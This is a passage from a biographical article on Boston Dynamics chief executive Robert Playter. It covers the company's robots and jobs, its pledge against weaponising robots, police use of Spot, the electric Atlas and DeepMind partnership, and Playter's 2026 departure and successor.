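After trials with the logistics firms DHL and Maersk, the company sent each customer an "after-action review" listing what had worked, what had failed and what the engineers would do about it. Playter admitted that showing weakness to a buyer was uncomfortable, but he thought it built trust because the customer could check at the next visit whether the company had fixed the problems.

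Unloading trucks is hard work, and the inside of a trailer can reach 120 °F (49 °C) in summer. Playter argued that Stretch would change such jobs more than remove them. He acknowledged to PwC that there "may be some displacement", but said that the people who used to unload the boxes would manage the robot, which would not require an advanced degree. He compared the change to farming's move from hand tools to machines, which he said nobody wants to reverse. In Warehouse Automation's *Boston Dynamics' CEO on Robots and Job Evolution*, he made a similar case for Spot, asking who would want to walk through a factory several times a day writing temperatures and pressures on a clipboard.

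Playter gave no figures for how many workers would move into the new roles, and in 2023 Stretch was too new for any to exist. He also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that customers would earn back the robot's price. A warehouse can do that by moving more boxes with the same staff or by paying fewer people to unload them, and only the first fits his argument. His best evidence was the labour shortage. Populations in richer countries are ageing, and he said customers repeatedly told him they could not fill these jobs. If so, the robot would often do work that nobody had applied for, but his argument would be weaker where workers are easy to find.

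### Fear of robots

As Spot left the laboratory, Playter had to answer people who found it frightening. He blamed fiction going back to *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot". He said on the podcast that generations of such stories had taught people to expect machines to turn on them. He thought the way his robots moved made the fear worse, because people had only seen living things move like animals and so assumed that the machine must be intelligent too.

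Playter told PwC that real robots were "not nearly as smart" as the ones in films and had no will of their own. That was true of Spot, which walked routes that people had programmed or took instructions from a tablet. He was more worried about software. He said engineers and regulators have long experience of making physical machines safe, but not of controlling a program that can spread around the world.

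All this addresses the fear that robots might act on their own, but not what a person might do with one, which Playter considered a reasonable concern.

### The ban on weapons and the open letter

Boston Dynamics prohibited armed robots in its contracts before Playter took over. In 2019 it leased Spot instead of selling it, partly so it could take robots back from customers who broke the rules, Perry said in WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics' Spot The Robot Dog* (2019). When open sales began, buyers had to agree not to arm the robot or intentionally use it as a weapon, CBS News' *Dog-Like Robot 'Spot' From Boston Dynamics Now On Sale* reported. The company even refused someone who wanted a Spot for a haunted house, according to Perry in the Daily Herald's *Dog-like robots now on sale for $75,000, with conditions*.

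Boston Dynamics has some means of enforcing the ban after a sale. The December 2025 version of its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) prohibits customers from intentionally using Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal, as a weapon, or to enable a weapon. A customer who does so loses the warranty and the software licence, and the company may disable the robot.

In 2022 people posted videos of commercial robots to which they had attached guns. Boston Dynamics organised a response, and on 6 October Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) published an open letter from six companies. The others were Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. The full text, which also appears on a signatory's website as ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, contains four promises:

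- The companies will not arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that runs them.
- They will not support others in doing so.
- They will review what customers intend to do with the robots "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The signatories also called on lawmakers to prohibit misuse and on everyone else in robotics to make a similar pledge. They exempted existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement, so they were not objecting to armed drones or other weapons that armies already have. The wording also seems to allow robots designed from the start for military use, since these would not be "general-purpose". The letter does not define a weapon, set a penalty or name anyone to check that the companies keep the pledge.

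Playter's main argument was that the industry depended on trust. "The industry that we're hoping to build only exists if people trust robots," he told PwC. This was a commercial reason as well as a moral one. He wanted governments to make rules, and said in a statement to Axios that the industry needed "policy that prohibits bad actors from misusing" the technology. He employed a policy director to talk to regulators and the public.

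Boston Dynamics was in an awkward position to lead such a campaign, because military contracts had paid for BigDog, PETMAN and much of its early research. According to Bartneck, Playter said this money had allowed the company to create its fundamental technology. The company still accepts military customers but limits what its robots do. In its ethical principles, it rules out weapons and autonomous targeting but welcomes government work that respects privacy and civil rights. *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities*, a company post that accompanied the letter, offers Spot to police and armed forces for tasks such as inspecting unexploded bombs and detecting gas. These limits would have allowed BigDog and PETMAN, since neither was a weapon. But they could also allow a robot that scouts ahead for soldiers, which would not satisfy critics who object to any military role.

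A voluntary pledge also cannot bind people who have not made it. Some of the robots in the videos came from companies that signed the letter, as The Robot Report pointed out, so the problem lay with buyers as well as manufacturers. By December 2022 a Chinese company had built a robot dog that carried a machine gun on its back and that a drone could drop into place, according to an update to Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). The signatories had conceded in the letter that their commitment was not enough by itself, so they asked for laws.

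### Police use of Spot

The most persistent objections concerned customers who kept to the contract. The Massachusetts State Police became the first US police force to use Spot when its bomb squad borrowed one from August to November 2019. Police used the robot as a mobile camera at two incidents. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts told WBUR that the public knew too little about what the police were doing and that a terms-of-service agreement was "just insufficient". The worry about weapons had a precedent in 2016, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb-disposal robot loaded with explosives, although the robot was not designed to kill. Perry replied that Boston Dynamics discussed the intended use with each customer beforehand and wanted Spot to gather information where it was too dangerous to send a person.

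New York's police department began trying out Spot in 2020 and called it Digidog. In spring 2021 officers took it to a domestic dispute in a public housing building, where they said it played no active part. Gizmodo's *NYPD was forced to abandon 'digidog'* reported that the department ended its $94,000 contract about three months early after a public outcry. Critics objected to the cost when city budgets were tight and to the robot's possible use in surveillance. Scientific American's *The NYPD's Robot Dog Was a Really Bad Idea* noted that Mayor Eric Adams brought Spot back in April 2023. The city had bought two of the robots for bomb threats and hostage situations and said they would carry no weapons, according to a news summary posted by Boston Dynamics.

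Playter discussed robots on the podcast POLITICO Tech, and the summary on the company's website mentions both the backlash over police use and his view that a robot takeover is a fantasy fuelled by fear. That view did not answer Crockford or the New York critics, who were worried about the police. His remarks to PwC were more relevant, since he said that robots should not intrude on anyone's privacy and that he wanted regulation.

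Police use has grown since then. Kelly (2025) reported in *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* that more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada had Spots by November 2025, out of about 2,000 robots in operation worldwide. One case shows how hard it can be to apply the ban on intimidation. In Hyannis, Massachusetts, in 2024, a man took his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The police used Spot to corner him before they moved in with tear gas, and the robot's operator said the man was "stunned" by it. Spot may have spared an officer from being shot, but the police used it for more than observation.

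Boston Dynamics has kept its ban on weapons and added conditions for the police. Under the December 2025 terms, US police forces must publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they receive it. The policy must cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons. Forces must also enrol in a training course. These terms partly meet what Crockford asked for in 2019, although the seller is responsible for enforcing them.

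Crockford also wanted a law on police robots. Massachusetts had none in 2019, and campaigners were still pressing for state and federal rules three years after the open letter. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Kelly that the public cannot rely on a company's goodwill, just as the rules on using a gun do not depend on who made it. Her group was not waiting for a law on this particular technology, and in the meantime she wanted police forces to disclose what they use and to involve city councils and elected oversight bodies.

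## The electric Atlas, retirement and a successor, 2024–2026

In April 2024 Boston Dynamics retired the hydraulic Atlas and introduced an all-electric humanoid under the same name. Playter described it as the latest result of almost 15 years of work on humanoids. It was the first humanoid the company meant to sell, following its earlier products Spot and Stretch.

### From oil to electric motors

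The old Atlas moved its joints with pressurized oil, as BigDog had. Hydraulic cylinders are small and light for the force they produce, but they need a pump, valves and hoses, and they leak when something breaks. Boston Dynamics marked the robot's retirement with a video of its mishaps, and Drives & Controls noted that several ended with fluid gushing out.

Electric joints don't leak hydraulic fluid, but a motor small enough to fit inside a joint spins fast and produces little turning force. Gears multiply the force but add weight and friction and can slow the joint's response. In IEEE Spectrum's *Boston Dynamics’ Robert Playter on the New Atlas*, Playter said the company had faced the same choice with Spot and found that it could build light electric motors with "sufficient responsiveness and strength". For Atlas, the engineers designed even more compact actuators. He said the new robot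 was stronger than the hydraulic one, and stronger at most of its joints than an elite athlete.

Electric motors also gave the robot a wider range of motion. The rod of a hydraulic cylinder travels a fixed distance, so it can swing a joint only through a limited arc, whereas a motor can keep turning. In its first video, the electric Atlas got up from the floor in a way that no person could. Playter acknowledged that the engineers were partly having fun, but he also said that a robot that can rotate its body above its legs does not have to take several steps to face the other way.

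The change also made the robot easier to manufacture. In Boston Dynamics' announcement of the later product version (2026), Zack Jackowski, who ran the Atlas programme, said that it had far fewer unique parts and that every component suited the car industry's suppliers. Hyundai Mobis, the carmaker's parts affiliate, agreed to supply the actuators. Finance chief Amanda McMaster said in an interview that these make up about 70% of the cost of an Atlas's parts and that Mobis will sell them without a profit (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*).

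Boston Dynamics has not published a price for Atlas. Pearl (2026), in *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout*, cited expert estimates that each robot costs $130,000 to $140,000 to build and would cost about $30,000 once the company had made 50,000. If parts account for most of the present cost, the components other than the actuators cost about $40,000, so cheaper actuators alone could not bring the total down to $30,000.

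### Why Playter thought the time was right

Playter told IEEE Spectrum that the company had not wanted to announce a humanoid product until it was convinced that "there is a path to a product". Its engineers had used the old Atlas to practise moving car struts and looked for suitable factory jobs before they showed the new robot. He had learned this approach from Spot, which he called "a technology looking for a product". Like Stretch, Atlas would start with a known market, in its case handling heavy, awkwardly shaped parts in factories.

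Unlike Stretch, Atlas would need to do more than one job, because Playter thought few repetitive tasks could justify such a complicated machine on their own. He admitted that nobody had yet proved a humanoid could do several jobs. The company had learned how to make a robot balance, move and carry things at the same time, but not how to make it pick up any one of a thousand different parts. He expected AI to be one of the tools that would help.

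The company later gave AI more weight in explaining its timing. When it announced a partnership with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, Boston Dynamics (2026) said it had waited until 2024 because only then was it clear that AI had sped up robot training. Competition probably mattered too. In its 2024 announcement, Boston Dynamics said that it had been one of the only companies investing seriously in humanoids a decade earlier and that the industry now looked very different.

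### Google DeepMind and the product version

If engineers have to program each movement, every new part or shelf means more work. Boston Dynamics therefore looked for partners whose AI models could learn tasks. In 2024 it began working with the Toyota Research Institute on "large behavior models", which learn whole-body movements from data. Playter said in Boston Dynamics' *New Joint Research Agreement Combines World-Leading Teams in Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* that there had "never been a more exciting time" for robotics.

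The DeepMind partnership followed on 5 January 2026, almost nine years after Google agreed to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank. The two companies planned to adapt DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models to Atlas. Such models turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot movements. DeepMind had hired Aaron Saunders, Boston Dynamics' former chief technology officer, in November 2025, The Decoder reported in *Google Deepmind's Gemini Robotics models will power Boston Dynamics' Atlas*.

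On the same day, at the CES trade show in Las Vegas, Boston Dynamics unveiled the product version of Atlas. It has 56 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), reaches up to 2.3 metres and can lift 50 kg. When its battery runs low, it walks to a charging station and swaps the battery itself. An operator can control it remotely or steer it from a tablet. According to Hyundai Motor Group (2026), most tasks take less than a day to teach, and Boston Dynamics said that a skill learned by one robot could be copied to all the others. These were the makers' claims, and the Atlas that performed live on stage was a prototype.

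Playter called the electric Atlas "the best robot we have ever built" and described it as a first step towards robots that could help people at home. When Google owned the company, he had resisted Larry Page's push for a cheap household robot, and he was still putting factories first.

### Orders and targets

Boston Dynamics had commitments for every Atlas it planned to deploy in 2026. The robots were due to go to DeepMind and to Hyundai's new robot training centre in Georgia, so none was going to an independent industrial customer. Other customers would have to wait until early 2027.

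Hyundai had already said in 2025 that it would buy tens of thousands of robots from the company. At CES it set out these targets:

- By 2028 it aims to have the capacity to make 30,000 robots a year.
- In 2028 it plans to start using Atlas for parts sequencing, which means arranging parts in the order in which workers will need them.
- By 2030 it wants Atlas to assemble components.

The first target is for capacity, so it does not commit Hyundai to producing 30,000 robots in 2028. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) placed production at Hyundai's car plant near Savannah, Georgia. Pearl reported that a plan presented to investors in May would send 25,000 of the robots to Hyundai and Kia factories and 5,000 to other buyers. McMaster later said Hyundai had committed to about 50,000 robots.

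*C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics* (Jones, 2026) reports that, according to former employees, the company was making roughly four Atlas robots a month in 2026. A rate of 30,000 a year is 2,500 a month, more than 600 times as many. A spokesperson told Jones that the company was switching from the prototype to the production version and was "quickly scaling up".

### Playter's resignation

In early February 2026, Boston Dynamics posted a video of its research Atlas robots attempting tumbling passes, more than 30 years after the 3D Biped's somersault. On 10 February, Playter emailed staff to say he was stepping down. *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter is stepping down after six years* (Bonifield, 2026) reports that the change took effect immediately. McMaster became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one, and Playter set 27 February as his last day.

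In his email, which Wessling published in full, Playter called the decision "incredibly difficult" but gave no reason. The company said he planned to retire. Playter wrote that his task had been to turn an "innovation lab" into a "sustainable, scalable business" without losing its talent and culture, and that the company had managed this well. He cited the commercial progress of Spot and Stretch, Atlas's renewed position in its industry, and closer ties with Hyundai and DeepMind. He added that the next chief executive would bring "the experience and energy required for this next phase", in which the company would have to mass-produce robots.

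In the most personal part of the email, Playter wrote that his most rewarding experiences in both sport and business had come "as a teammate". In a tribute, Raibert told Wessling that over their 27 years of working together, Playter had built the teams and had helped "us all to stay sane". Raibert also said he admired what Playter and his team had achieved since taking over.

Boston Dynamics appointed his successor eight months later. Reports of the appointment, including Pearl's and KSL's *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO*, mention no new post for Playter.

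### Reports of pressure from the board

A different account of the departure appeared in May, when Jones reported that the chief operating officer and the chief strategy officer had left after Playter, and that former employees said the board had pushed the executives out. They said the directors were unhappy that the company's lead over competitors was shrinking, and that the company was under pressure to deliver working humanoids to Hyundai faster. In the statement Jones quoted, the spokesperson did not directly address the claim but said the changes would prepare the company for mass production.

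The sources were anonymous and spoke about the executives as a group. Jones wrote that Playter "retired" and gave no separate account of how the board had treated him. Not all the departures look like dismissals. Saunders went to DeepMind before Playter resigned. Marc Theermann, the strategy chief, co-founded a company that makes cuddly robots, including a lavender poodle built on Spot. Boston Dynamics is a partner in that venture, according to *The Boston Dynamics spinout building robots you’ll actually want to hug* (Garfinkle, 2026).

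The concern about competitors had some basis. 虎嗅网's *波士顿动力，等来救兵？* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business news site, cited BMW's figures for a ten-month trial at a car plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid made by the American company Figure moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of work. Humanoids from Agility Robotics had moved more than 100,000 containers in a warehouse. Atlas had no comparable record of factory work when Playter left.

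Boston Dynamics was also losing more money. Hyundai Glovis, a shareholder, disclosed that the company lost 528.4 billion won (about $370 million) in 2025 and nearly 1.7 trillion won (about $1.2 billion) from 2021 to 2025, according to a Reuters report repeated by 虎嗅网. The 2025 loss was roughly 80% higher than the average for the previous four years. The five-year total exceeds the $1.1 billion at which Hyundai's original deal valued the company.

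Although an accounting loss can differ from a cash shortfall, losses of this size make it very unlikely that the company met the cash-flow forecast Playter made in 2020. The reported figures omit revenue, so they cannot show how much of the growing loss came from developing Atlas and how much from weak sales. Playter's "sustainable" business had products and customers, but it still depended on its owner's money.

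The losses and the competition make it plausible that the board wanted a change, but the direct evidence that it forced Playter out consists of accounts from unnamed former employees.

### McMaster's interim term

McMaster had been finance chief for six years. About two weeks into the new job she reorganised the entire company, a change she said the company had been "very slow to make". She also argued that Boston Dynamics needed to seek out buyers, because unsolicited enquiries would eventually run out. During her term the company announced a 323,000-square-foot (30,000 m²) expansion in Waltham.

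In the summer SoftBank gave up its last stake in the company. Under the original sale contract, if Boston Dynamics did not go public within a set period, SoftBank could require Hyundai to buy its remaining shares, and Hyundai could require SoftBank to sell them (양, 2026, *日 소뱅 보유 보스턴다이내믹스 9% 잔여지분 향방 주목*). Hyundai announced on 16 July that SoftBank had used its option (설, 2026, *日 소프트뱅크, '보스턴다이나믹스' 지분 풋옵션 행사*). Hyundai was therefore obliged to buy, although Nam (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, reported that the purchase would also help the group prepare for a stock-market listing.

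SoftBank's stake had shrunk from 20% to 9.65% by then. In June, *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the price, which implies a value of about $3.4 billion for the whole company, three times its value in the original deal. In September a Hyundai executive said a listing in 2027 was unlikely, 虎嗅网 reported.

The Georgia training centre opened that month. Atlas robots there began learning to sort car parts and arrange them in assembly order. Hyundai plans to retrain the robots repeatedly, using records of their movements at the centre combined with data from its working factories.

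### A chief executive from the AI industry

Rohit Prasad became chief executive on 7 October 2026. He had spent 12 years at Amazon, where he helped build the voice assistant Alexa and later led development of the company's Nova AI models. Before that he worked on machine learning at Raytheon BBN Technologies for nearly 14 years, according to INDIA New England News' *Boston Dynamics Appoints Rohit Prasad as Chief Executive Officer* (2026). He was the first permanent chief executive from outside Boston Dynamics. Raibert and Playter both came from the Leg Lab, whereas Prasad's background, as Pearl pointed out, is mainly in AI.

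Boston Dynamics said it wanted Prasad to speed up its work on "physical AI", Hyundai's term for machines that gather data from the real world and make their own decisions. Jaehoon Chang, the board's chair, praised his "proven ability to turn AI into products at global scale". The choice suggests the board now sees learning and sales, more than balance or strength, as the company's main problems. It also fits Playter's admission in 2024 that a humanoid's ability to handle many different parts was still unproven.

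The board still cares about hardware, because Hyundai's targets depend on making reliable robots cheaply. Hyundai can contribute factories and suppliers, but it has less experience with the kind of AI that Prasad developed at Amazon. 虎嗅网 argued that the cost of adapting Atlas to each new workplace would decide whether Boston Dynamics could sell it widely. If engineers have to reprogram the robot for every new part, each sale becomes a separate engineering project. Mistakes are also more serious than they were with Alexa, because a humanoid that fails can stop a production line or injure someone, while a wrong answer may only annoy a user.
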